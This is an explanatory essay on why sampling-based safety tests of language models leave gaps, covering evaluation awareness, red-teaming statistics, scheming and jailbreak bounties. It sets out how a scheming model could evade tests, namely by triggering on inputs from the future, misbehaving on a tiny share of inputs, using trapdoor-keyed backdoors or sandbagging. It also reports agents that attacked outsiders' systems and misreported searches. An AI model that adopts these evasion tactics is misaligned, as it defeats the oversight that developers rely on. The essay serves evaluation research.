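# Worst-case tests and evidence from model internals as alternatives to sampling an AI model's behaviour

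## Why testing a sample of situations leaves a gap

Before releasing a language model, an AI company runs it on a large set of test inputs and examines the outputs. If the model refuses the dangerous requests and behaves well on the rest, the company cites the results as evidence that the model will behave well in use. As in an opinion poll or a drug trial, this inference from a sample to a much larger whole can fail because the sample is too small or contains the wrong cases. With language models, it can also fail because a model can sometimes tell that it is being tested and act differently.

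Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that depends less on which situations are sampled. Some search for situations where the model behaves worst, some build arguments that would hold even if the model were trying to cause harm, and others look inside the network for signs of what it will do. How much of ordinary testing these methods can replace depends on what that testing can and cannot establish.

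### What a behavioural test measures

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probabilities depend only on the network's weights (the numbers set during training) and the text it is given, which researchers call the context. The context includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and, if the model works as an agent, whatever its tools return, such as a program's output or an error message.

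Dependence on context makes AI models useful, since the same weights can serve as a tutor in one product and a programmer in another. It also means that good behaviour in one context is only indirect evidence about the next, and small differences between contexts can matter a good deal. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports a test of Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 in an environment that offers a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one extra sentence at the top of the prompt stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% against 53%). The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

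Nobody can try every context. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 sequences of only ten tokens, and real contexts run to thousands. So testers rely on behavioural sampling: they run the model on a set of test contexts and infer from the outputs how it behaves in general. Write q(x) for the probability that the model misbehaves in context x, and D(x) for how often x occurs in real use. D is the deployment distribution, and the failure rate in deployment is

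$$p_{\text{dep}} = \sum_x D_{\text{dep}}(x)\, q(x).$$

A test suite estimates the same sum, but it weights the contexts the testers chose by how often they occur in the suite. The suite's coverage is how well those contexts represent the ones in deployment, including rare ones.

"Misbehaves" here covers both misuse and misalignment. In misuse, a person gets the model to help with something harmful, such as making a weapon. In misalignment, the model takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. The same sum applies to both, but the contexts arise differently. Someone trying to misuse the model deliberately chooses contexts and moves towards those that work, which shifts the deployment distribution towards contexts where it gives harmful help. Contexts that bring out misalignment may arise during ordinary work, without anyone looking for them.

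Developers increasingly present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case starts from a claim (for example, that a model in a given product will cause a given harm less often than some tolerable rate), breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. When that evidence is a test result, the argument also needs a linking assumption, a premise that justifies extending the result from the tested contexts to untested ones. Most of the problems with behavioural sampling come from this assumption, which developers often leave unstated.

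Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three conditions that must all hold to infer a model's safety from a sample of tests. The sample must be large enough to separate a real difference from noise, the test inputs must represent deployment, and good performance must carry over beyond the test items, so that a pass is evidence of safety and not of having learned to pass. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI reached a similar list from practice. They write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most current evaluations cover too little, use unrepresentative inputs and are recognisable as tests.

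### Too few tests for a rare failure

Suppose, generously, that the test contexts are independent draws from the deployment distribution itself. A model with failure rate p passes one test with probability 1 − p and passes n tests with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

A run without failures (a null result) makes large values of p implausible, but it does not show that p is zero. Setting the probability of passing every test to 5% gives the point where the implausible values begin: e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, meaning that a model with any higher rate would have failed at least one test more than 95% of the time.

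For 10,000 clean runs the bound is 3 in 10,000, so the result is still compatible with a model that fails 300 times in every million uses. That rate would be a nuisance if the failures were rude replies, but intolerable if they were usable instructions for a chemical weapon.

The same formula gives the chance of false certification, which means passing a model that has the failure rate the test was meant to rule out.

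| True failure rate | Passes 1,000 tests | Passes 10,000 tests | Passes 100,000 tests | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | under 0.01% | practically never | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 1 |

For common failures the numbers are encouraging. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts suffice to keep false certification below 5% when the rate to be excluded is 1 in 100, and AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, though, a model would get through all 520 without a failure 59% of the time. Kaur's conclusion is that existing benchmarks are adequate for frequent kinds of harm and several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones, and that for the latter the field should ask for other kinds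 of evidence instead of bigger benchmarks. (How far a clean result should move someone's belief is a separate question, which turns on likelihood ratios.)

This arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent. If 10,000 prompts are 200 rewordings each of 50 basic requests, and the model tends to treat all rewordings of a request alike, the suite is closer to 50 independent tests than to 10,000. The bound is then about 6%, not 0.03%.

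### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

A typical test set contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models answer billions a day, so a failure rate far below what the tests can detect still produces failures daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt to predict failures at that scale without running that many tests.

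Jones and colleagues start from the fact that running each query only once loses information. If the model refuses one query every time and another 999 times in 1,000, a single run of each will almost always show a refusal for both. Repeated sampling can tell them apart, and so can reading the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, with less computation. They call the chance that a given query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, written q(x) in the sum above. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries where this probability is highest, so the quantity to forecast is Q(n), the level that only one query in n exceeds.

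The forecast goes as follows. Measure the elicitation probability q of each of m test queries and convert it into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln q),$$

which spreads out the tiny probabilities and rises as q rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, holds that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. The team assumes one of them, the Gumbel shape, for which the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

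$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, extends the line to S = 1/n, and converts the score at that point back into a probability, Q(n). On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

In an invented example, the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability q of about 1 in 9 million (−ln q = 16), and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of about 1 in 3,000 (−ln q = 8). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves −ln q, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is −ln q = 4, a probability of about 2%, and for 100,000 queries it is 2, or about 14%. A tester who had sampled each of the 1,000 queries once would most likely have seen no failures.

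To check the method on misuse, the team had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models. In most of the experiments, the "behaviour" was one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because calculating its probability takes little compute. The forecast of the worst query's elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team forecast 90,000 queries from 900. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were large. A simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4. It also forecast too low a probability 72%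 of the time, against 34% for the tail method. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they can lead a developer to think a model is safer than it is.

To study misaligned actions, the team generated 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test set had made a bad answer more than 50% likely, the average error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal method. The team acknowledges that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it acts.

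In the experiments, the method extrapolates from a sample to sets of queries up to three orders of magnitude larger, and the researchers expect it to go further. But it bases the forecast only on the ten highest scores. If a model misbehaves only when some feature is present, and no test query contains that feature, those scores reflect some other weakness, and a line fitted to them can't predict the hidden one. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. They hope that past usage will often represent future usage, but warn that adversaries adapt to the model and that users will take new models into new settings.

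### Test contexts unlike those of deployment

Without that assumption, a test that finds no failures bounds the failure rate only when situations occur with the same frequencies as in the test. Bounding the failure rate in deployment, where the frequencies may differ, requires a further premise about how the two sets of frequencies relate.

The simplest such premise is that no context is more than K times as frequent in deployment as in testing. Each term in the deployment sum is then at most K times the matching term in the test sum, so the deployment failure rate is at most K times the test failure rate. If n tests produce no failures, the bound on the deployment failure rate is 3K/n. With 10,000 tests and K = 10, the bound is 3 in 1,000. With K = 10,000, the formula gives 3, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. If some deployment contexts never appear in the tests,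 no finite K exists. Testers can seldom check the premise, because they would need to know the deployment distribution in advance.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves how bad the situation can get for passive testing, where the evaluator draws test contexts at random and sees only outputs. Imagine two models. One is safe. The other produces the same outputs except in a set of trigger contexts, which make up at most a share ε of the tests and at least a share δ of deployment. Let L be the difference in average harm between trigger contexts and the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m independent tests, whatever rule the evaluator uses to turn results into an estimate of deployment risk, the expected error on at least one of the two models is no smaller than

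$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The reason is easy to follow. The chance that m tests contain no trigger is (1 − ε)^m, and in that event both models have given the evaluator the same evidence. She has to give both the same estimate, although their true risks lie at least δL apart, so the estimate must be wrong for one of them by at least half that distance. (Averaged over the two models, this argument gives δL/2; Srivastava's proof takes a more general route and settles for the weaker δL/4.)

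Suppose a trigger occurs in one in a million test contexts and in 10% of deployment contexts, and an evaluator runs 100,000 tests, with L = 1. The tests miss the trigger with probability (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. The bound is then 0.1/4 × 0.905 ≈ 0.023, so no estimation method can guarantee an expected error below 2.3 percentage points when the true risk is either 0 or 10%. If all 100,000 tests are clean, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 30 failures in a million, but the unsafe model would fail 100,000 times in a million in deployment. The evaluator would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once.

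The theorem concerns a pair of models constructed to be hard to tell apart, and it gives no reason to think that real models resemble them. A real flaw of this kind might well leave traces in ordinary contexts that an evaluator could find. But a mismatch between tests and deployment can arise without malice or exotic engineering. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter. An agent may similarly face a situation that no one thought to write down. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation went beyond the exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill, not conduct towards outsiders. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, OpenAI says the models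 had become highly focused on solving the evaluation.

After other incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and wrote new adversarial evaluations based on the failures it had seen. The company said that a useful evaluation should match real deployment in both the distribution and the length of tasks. Writing tests from past failures improves coverage of those failures.

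A more systematic remedy is to take the test contexts from real use. Williams and colleagues start from de-identified conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. Language-model graders then count the misbehaviour in the replies. Across several releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI measured after release. One forecast was 21 times too low. The team predicted that, in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and fewer to changes in what users asked.

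Williams and colleagues also tested a poorer match by replacing recent traffic with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. This modest increase suggests that the linking assumption can be fairly robust for ordinary chat, but it is much weaker evidence about agents with new tools. They caution against reading their results as evidence of robustness to step changes in what a model can do. The method also shares the first problem, that a sample can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, its chance of appearing is roughly 10%.

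### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. In terms of the sum, it is a special case of mismatch, because the cues that reveal a test are part of the context. Ordinary mismatch comes from situations the testers left out, and they can reduce it by testing a wider range. But if every test contains some cue that it is a test, and the model's behaviour depends on that cue, more tests of the same kind won't reduce the mismatch.

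Tests contain cues that distinguish them from real use. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from every traditional test suite as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated deployment. The format was often enough to identify a test, as with exam-style questions or a request for a file named as a solution. GPT-5.2 raised the possibility of evaluation less often when it wasn't asked. In a suite that tests for scheming, it reasoned explicitly that someone was evaluating its alignment in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real use.

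Suppose a model passes 10,000 such tests but always behaves well when it recognises one, so that only unrecognised tests are informative about deployment. If it recognises only the 26.8% of tests in which it says so, roughly 7,320 informative tests remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 to about 4 in 10,000. If it recognises every test that the detector could pick out, which for the scheming suite was 99.99%, one informative test remains, and that test can rule out only failure rates above 95%. The true number of informative tests is presumably somewhere between these two, because spotting a test when asked is different from noticing it in the middle of a task and acting on it, but nobody has measured it well.

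Developers have said publicly that this affects their own evidence. OpenAI writes on its alignment research blog that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. According to Kumari's blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August and considers it possible that its models are aware of evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. This would weaken behavioural tests as evidence about alignment. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities, because someone told it to or because it expected less monitoring as a result. Anthropic says it will keep making its tests more realistic while maintaining arguments, such as those based on monitoring in deployment, that do not depend on realistic tests. On its Alignment Science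 blog, Anthropic reports signs of evaluation awareness in some of its audit runs. Its researchers drew their main case studies from runs in which the model did not mention an evaluation, but they concede that this precaution is far from sufficient.

OpenAI published a comparable statement on 3 December 2026. *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the company's methods into fixed test sets, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company wrote that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, and that evaluation awareness can lead it to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in use. Stronger models notice inconsistent tool outputs, synthetic data, or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. A test environment that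 was realistic enough for one model may be recognisable as a test to its successor, so developers have to keep updating their environments to keep them realistic.

The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as reporting more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

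*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), the best comparison so far, found that six models all behaved worse in a safety test than in comparable situations from real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The test, whose name Infobae gives in Spanish as "respect warnings", checks whether an agent heeds a warning that it meets in the middle of a long task. The real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The models did worse in the test even though they mentioned being evaluated more often there, in 57% to 84% of test runs compared with 5% to 23% of real ones.

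Success seems to have depended on the model's guess about what the test was for. Runs succeeded 61% of the time when the model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, but only 23% of the time when it took the warning for a planted malicious instruction that it was supposed to resist. Hsu and Arnesen then told the agent that it was in an evaluation, which produced no significant change in the success rate. Naming the right objective raised the rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. The test cases are only approximately matched to real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample.

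Tests can make a model look better than it is. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 took far fewer shortcuts once the prompt mentioned a benchmark. A safety case therefore cannot treat a clean result as conservative, as it could if tests always made models look worse. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model, the test and how the model interprets the test, and an evaluator who does not know the direction cannot correct for it. Researchers have tried to stop models from recognising tests, by making the tests more realistic or by steering the models' internal activations, but the assumption linking test results to behaviour in deployment is then that these methods worked.

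### Three other kinds of evidence

Each alternative to behavioural sampling tries to avoid relying on part of the linking assumption. In worst-case testing, testers or other AI models search for a context in which the model fails, instead of waiting for one to turn up in a sample. A second approach is to make safety claims that hold even if the model misbehaves, either because it lacks the ability to cause the harm or because safeguards would stop the attempt. The third is to inspect the model's internals, using detectors that read its activations, audits for hidden goals, or estimates of tiny failure probabilities computed from the weights.

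Much of this programme goes back to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote blog posts on worst-case performance in 2018 and 2019. He worried that a model trained for good average performance can still fail catastrophically on a rare input, and that some failures are unacceptable even if they happen only once. The 2018 post discusses adversarial training (training on inputs found by searching for cases where the model fails), interpretability and formal verification as possible remedies. Arguments that assume the model misbehaves and address whether it could do damage became prominent later. Christiano wanted a worst-case claim, which covers every context in a stated set. Such a claim does not depend on the frequencies D(x), but someone still has to state the set, and it has to include the contexts that will arise in deployment.

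## Searching for the worst case, and what it means to find nothing

In adversarial red-teaming, people or AI models play the part of an opponent and try to make the model under test behave badly. Behavioural sampling estimates an average, the sum of D(x)q(x) over all contexts. A red team is after the maximum,

$$\max_{x \in X} q(x),$$

where X is the set of contexts the claim covers. If a team could show that this maximum was close to zero, it would have the kind of worst-case claim that Christiano wanted.

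Red teams cannot try every context in a realistic set, so they search for the worst ones. They can write prompts by hand and revise them after reading the answers, or use language models to generate attacks in bulk. If they have access to the weights, they can also calculate which changes to an input would push the output towards a harmful answer. With any of these methods, the worst context found gives only a lower bound on the maximum across the set.

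A search that finds a failure is therefore easier to interpret than one that finds nothing. Once a red team has obtained and reproduced a harmful answer, the failure exists, whatever the model does elsewhere. Kaur calculates that if the procedure mistakenly reports a harmful output with probability ε, a reproduced finding is about 1/ε times as probable for a model that can produce the output as for one that cannot. If ε is 1%, it is about 100 times as probable. When a search finds nothing, there may be no failure, or the team may not have looked in the right place. The result favours the first explanation only to the extent that the team would have found a failure if there were one.

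### How far a clean search should move a belief

Let q₁ be the probability that a red-team campaign brings out the harmful behaviour if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the probability that it does so if the model is acceptable. These elicitation rates apply to a whole campaign, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast the elicitation probability of a single query. The rate q₀ is rarely zero, because an acceptable model can produce something bad under enough pressure, and a grader can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one.

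A campaign finds nothing with probability 1 − q₁ if the model is unsafe and 1 − q₀ if it is acceptable. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio of a null result, and for n independent campaigns it is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds after the campaigns that the model is unsafe are the odds beforehand multiplied by Λ. If Λ is 1/9, someone who started at even odds ends at odds of 1 to 9, a 10% probability that the model is unsafe.

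Kaur works through two cases in which a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models (q₁ = 0.9). In the first, it also succeeds against 10% of acceptable models, so a single null result cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of 9. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to match that, if an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model half as often. In the second case, the campaign succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, so a null result cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five null results together cut them by less than a single one does in the first case.

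| Procedure | q₁ | q₀ | Null results | Odds of "unsafe" fall by a factor of | Probability of "unsafe", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 520 prompts | 0.001 per prompt | 0.0005 per prompt | 520 | 1.3 | 44% |
| Campaign that separates the two kinds of model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| The same campaign, repeated | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 81 | 1.2% |
| Campaign that breaks nearly everything | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.5 | 40% |
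| The same campaign, repeated | 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 7.6 | 12% |
| Campaign that breaks both kinds equally often | 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 1 | 50% |

The attack success rate, the figure that red teams most often report, is not enough to distinguish these campaigns. If even a formidable team breaks safe and unsafe models at nearly the same rate, its result may be weak evidence about a model's safety, whether it succeeds or fails. A successful campaign multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by q₁/q₀, which is 9 for the discriminating campaign and 1.06 for the other. Success in the second campaign proves that the model can fail, but gives almost no reason to think that it is worse than an acceptable one.

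Evaluators can easily misuse the formula by miscounting n. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each a reaction to the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. If the expert started from a bad idea, all the prompts may fail for the same reason. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Kaur considers counting prompts as trials the most likely way for an evaluator to exaggerate a clean result. Separate campaigns can also share a blind spot, in which case multiplying their likelihood ratios overstates the evidence.

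To know q₁, a team has to run its campaign on models that are known to be unsafe. For dangerous knowledge, that can be a version of the model without its safeguards. For misalignment, it has to be a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately trained to have a flaw. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures catch them, and that without this rate nobody can weigh a null result.

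Testing a method on a few reference models leaves q₁ uncertain, even if the method does well. If a team tests its method on ten independent model organisms and catches nine, the natural estimate of q₁ is 0.9, but the 95% lower confidence limit is about 0.61. At that limit, with q₀ at 0.1, a null result would multiply the odds that the model is acceptable by 2.3 rather than 9. The rate q₀ is harder to measure because it requires models that are known to be acceptable. An upper limit on q₀ is enough, since a higher q₀ only weakens the null result. If the model under test recognises tests more readily than the reference models do, a q₁ measured on them will be too high.

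How strong the evidence needs to be depends on the stakes. Let L be the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and let O be the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Deploying minimises expected loss only if the posterior odds are at most 1/L, so the null results must bring Λ down to 1/(L·O) or below. If the prior odds are even and L is 100, the threshold is 0.01. Two of the better campaigns just miss it (1/81 is about 0.012) and three meet it easily.

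Kaur's paper is a preprint from the research arm of APIsec, a security company. Kaur does not claim that the mathematics is new, and the algebra is short and easy to check. Kaur chose the elicitation rates in the examples to show how the formula behaves, and they do not describe any actual red team.

### Why a clean search says little about scheming

The most worrying misalignment hypothesis is that the model is scheming, meaning that it has seriously misaligned aims and deliberately works to get around the developer's safety measures. In Redwood Research's essay *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, Buck Shlegeris argues against relying on red-teaming to test for scheming. He accepts that a search might catch a scheming model, but doubts that finding nothing could come close to showing that a model isn't scheming.

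His argument starts from what a developer would need. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that her new model is a schemer. She wants a procedure that blocks 95% of schemers, and she will tolerate it blocking 10% of the models that aren't. Out of 1,000 models in this position, 200 are schemers. The procedure lets through 10 of them and 720 of the other 800, so the overall chance that she deploys a schemer is 1%. In the notation above, q₁ is 0.95 and q₀ is 0.10, and a pass has to cut the odds of scheming by a factor of 0.90/0.05 = 18, which Shlegeris rounds to 20.

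A requirement that strict leaves very little room for doubt about the method. Shlegeris considers a technique that gives the right answer 90% of the time and the wrong one otherwise. Its factor is only 9. If there is a one-in-ten chance that schemers know a way around the test, it fails to meet the standard, however many clean transcripts it produces. The developer would have to rule out every plausible way for the test to fail.

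Shlegeris thinks some of those ways are quite plausible. A schemer could act only on inputs it is sure no tester could have made up. An old example is a context that contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody is known to have factored it. In a less artificial example, a model working inside an AI company waits for a context of at least a million tokens, with research papers, experimental results and software that could only have come from two months after its release. Testers might be able to fake such a context, but it would take enormous effort, and they could hardly be certain they had left no sign that it was fake.

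The other strategy works even if the model cannot distinguish tests from real use. The model misbehaves on a tiny, arbitrary share of inputs, relying on deployment being much larger than testing. Shlegeris guesses that a developer could afford to test on about 0.1% as many inputs as the model will see in use. Suppose there are a million test inputs and a billion real ones, and the model attempts something catastrophic on one input in 100 million. The tests then have about a 1% chance of catching an attempt, while about ten attempts are expected in deployment. The strategy fails if the model will get only a few chances to do serious damage, because acting so rarely would probably mean missing them all.

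Both strategies require a model that can think of them and stick to them reliably. Shlegeris thinks it fairly likely that the first AI systems capable of transforming society could do this. He gives less weight to the possibility that a model could do harm so subtly that testers would see the harmful act and not recognise it, because he doubts that those early systems could manage it.

Innocent models also make strange mistakes. If one writes code with a security hole that it ought to have noticed, the tester has no easy way to tell carelessness from sabotage. This raises q₀, or forces the developer to set a lenient threshold, which lowers q₁. Training against similar tests further weakens a pass as evidence of innocence, since a schemer may learn from it to be careful whenever an input looks artificial. Developers have other reasons for such training, such as making their models harder to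 jailbreak.

Overall, Shlegeris thinks red-teaming might cut the odds of scheming by a factor of 2, and finds it hard to see how it could reach 10. With q₀ still at 0.10, a test that schemers evade 45% of the time would cut the odds by a factor of 2. That would lower the probability of scheming from 20% to about 11%, when the developer needed something closer to 1%.

Testers can search harder by using optimisation methods that draw on the model's weights, which can explore far more inputs than people can. But present-day models are not robust to this sort of pressure, and a hard enough search will find bad behaviour in almost any of them, whether or not the model is a schemer. Searching harder then raises q₀ along with q₁, which can put a campaign in the lower half of the table above.

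Testers could look at what kind of bad behaviour the search finds, as well as whether it finds any. A schemer under attack might pursue a goal coherently or reveal secrets that the testers could check, while an innocent model would just behave incoherently. Shlegeris thinks this idea has some merit, but replies that the search may turn up incoherent failures first because they are easier to find, and that a search aimed at coherent bad behaviour may find it in an innocent model too. When a search finds nothing, the developer can't be 95% sure that it would have caught a schemer, and even when it finds something dreadful, she can't be sure that the search didn't create it.

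Model organisms could, in principle, solve this problem. A team could train some models to scheme and others not to, run the same search on all of them, and measure both rates. Medical researchers measure the error rates of diagnostic tests in much the same way. The number of models needed is manageable. To be 95% confident that q₁ is at least 0.95, the team would have to catch 59 independently made schemers out of 59. It is harder to establish that the artificial schemers resemble real ones in the respects that matter, including how well they recognise a test. Shlegeris thinks it unlikely that anyone could be confident enough of that.

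This part of his case seems right, but his factor of 2 is also a guess about how schemers would behave, and no experiment supports it. If we cannot use model organisms to show that red-teaming is strong evidence, it is equally hard to show that the evidence is as weak as he believes. But in a safety case, whoever wants to deploy the model has the burden of proof, so this uncertainty is itself a reason not to rely on red-teaming.

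Shlegeris also worries about who interprets the results. The findings will often be ambiguous, so a developer will want to see them before deciding what counts as a pass, which leaves room to reach whatever conclusion suits her. She could also train the model on the alarming examples and run the test again. Shlegeris would not give up red-teaming, but he suggests that a reasonable developer in a hurry put three times as much effort into other measures that limit what a scheming model could do.

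Tests do sometimes find bad behaviour. On 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target depends on. In October, AISI followed up with an investigation into why another model, Mythos 5, had pursued the same kind of unsanctioned attack during one of AISI's cyber tests. It takes separate work to establish whether such actions reflect a hidden goal, a narrow focus on the task or confusion about what was allowed, which is roughly what Shlegeris predicted.

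### What outputs alone cannot guarantee

Shlegeris's doubts depend on how schemers would behave. Srivastava asks what a tester who sees only outputs can guarantee in the worst case. He extends his analysis from random draws to a tester who chooses each query based on all previous answers.

To show that choosing may not help, he scatters the triggers through the space of inputs as if by lottery, so that each input has a probability ε of being one. Learning that some input is harmless says nothing about its neighbours. Every query then has the same chance ε of hitting a trigger, however cleverly the tester picks it, and m queries hit one with probability at most mε. The expected error of her estimate of deployment risk is, in the worst case, at least

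$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1 - m\varepsilon),$$

where L is again the difference in harm between trigger inputs and the rest. With one trigger in a million inputs, L = 1 and 100,000 queries, she has at most a 10% chance of finding a trigger, and the bound on her error is about 2 in 10 million.

That is a far smaller error than the 2.3 percentage points in the earlier example about random draws, where the triggers were rare in testing but made up a tenth of deployment. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in deployment as they are among all inputs, so this theorem shows only that a clever search can miss a rare failure. Real flaws are also seldom scattered so evenly. Red teams rely on almost-successful attacks, which usually help them find better ones.

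Srivastava uses cryptography to show that a failure could be constant in deployment and still invisible to every adaptive tester. His construction relies on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves only if applying the function to π gives x. Whoever holds the key can work out the matching π for any x, so in deployment every input can be a trigger. A tester without the key would have to guess, and would have no real chance of finding a trigger in any feasible number of guesses.

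The result depends on several conditions. Trapdoor functions must exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. The tester must have limited computing power and see only the model's inputs and outputs. Someone in the deployment environment must hold the key and supply the triggers. The tester must also be unable to compute the function even in its easy direction. Srivastava stresses this last condition, because otherwise the tester could pick any π, compute the matching x and trigger the behaviour. A tester who extracted the function from the model's weights could do this.

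So the theorem fits sabotage by an insider, who plants a backdoor and keeps the key, much better than it fits a model that went wrong in ordinary training. Shlegeris's example of papers from the future gets a similar effect without an accomplice, because the key is information that is present in deployment but did not exist during testing.

### Counting the hours of failed attack

Red teams that work on misuse mostly claim only that people with a given level of skill searched for a harmful context for a given time and failed to find one, which is a more modest claim than that none exists. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field.

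Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain why they focus on universal jailbreaks. Someone without training who wanted to make a chemical or biological weapon would need detailed help with many separate steps and could not check the answers himself. A universal jailbreak would get him much further than one lucky answer, because it in effect removes the model's safeguards.

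The Anthropic team added two AI models around Claude, one to screen what the user sends and the other to screen Claude's reply as it is written. The team trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution. They invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team estimates from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,200 to 7,400, and summarises this as "over 3,000".

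No participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the standard was full detail, no one got answers to more than six. Participants did obtain some harmful information. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, not in the classifiers. It is fair to exclude that fault from a test of classifiers, but an attacker could still have used it, and the team concludes that red-teaming must cover the infrastructure too.

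The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The team then built a more practical version, which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and blocked over 95% of automated attacks in testing. People therefore spent those thousands of hours testing the prototype, not the practical version.

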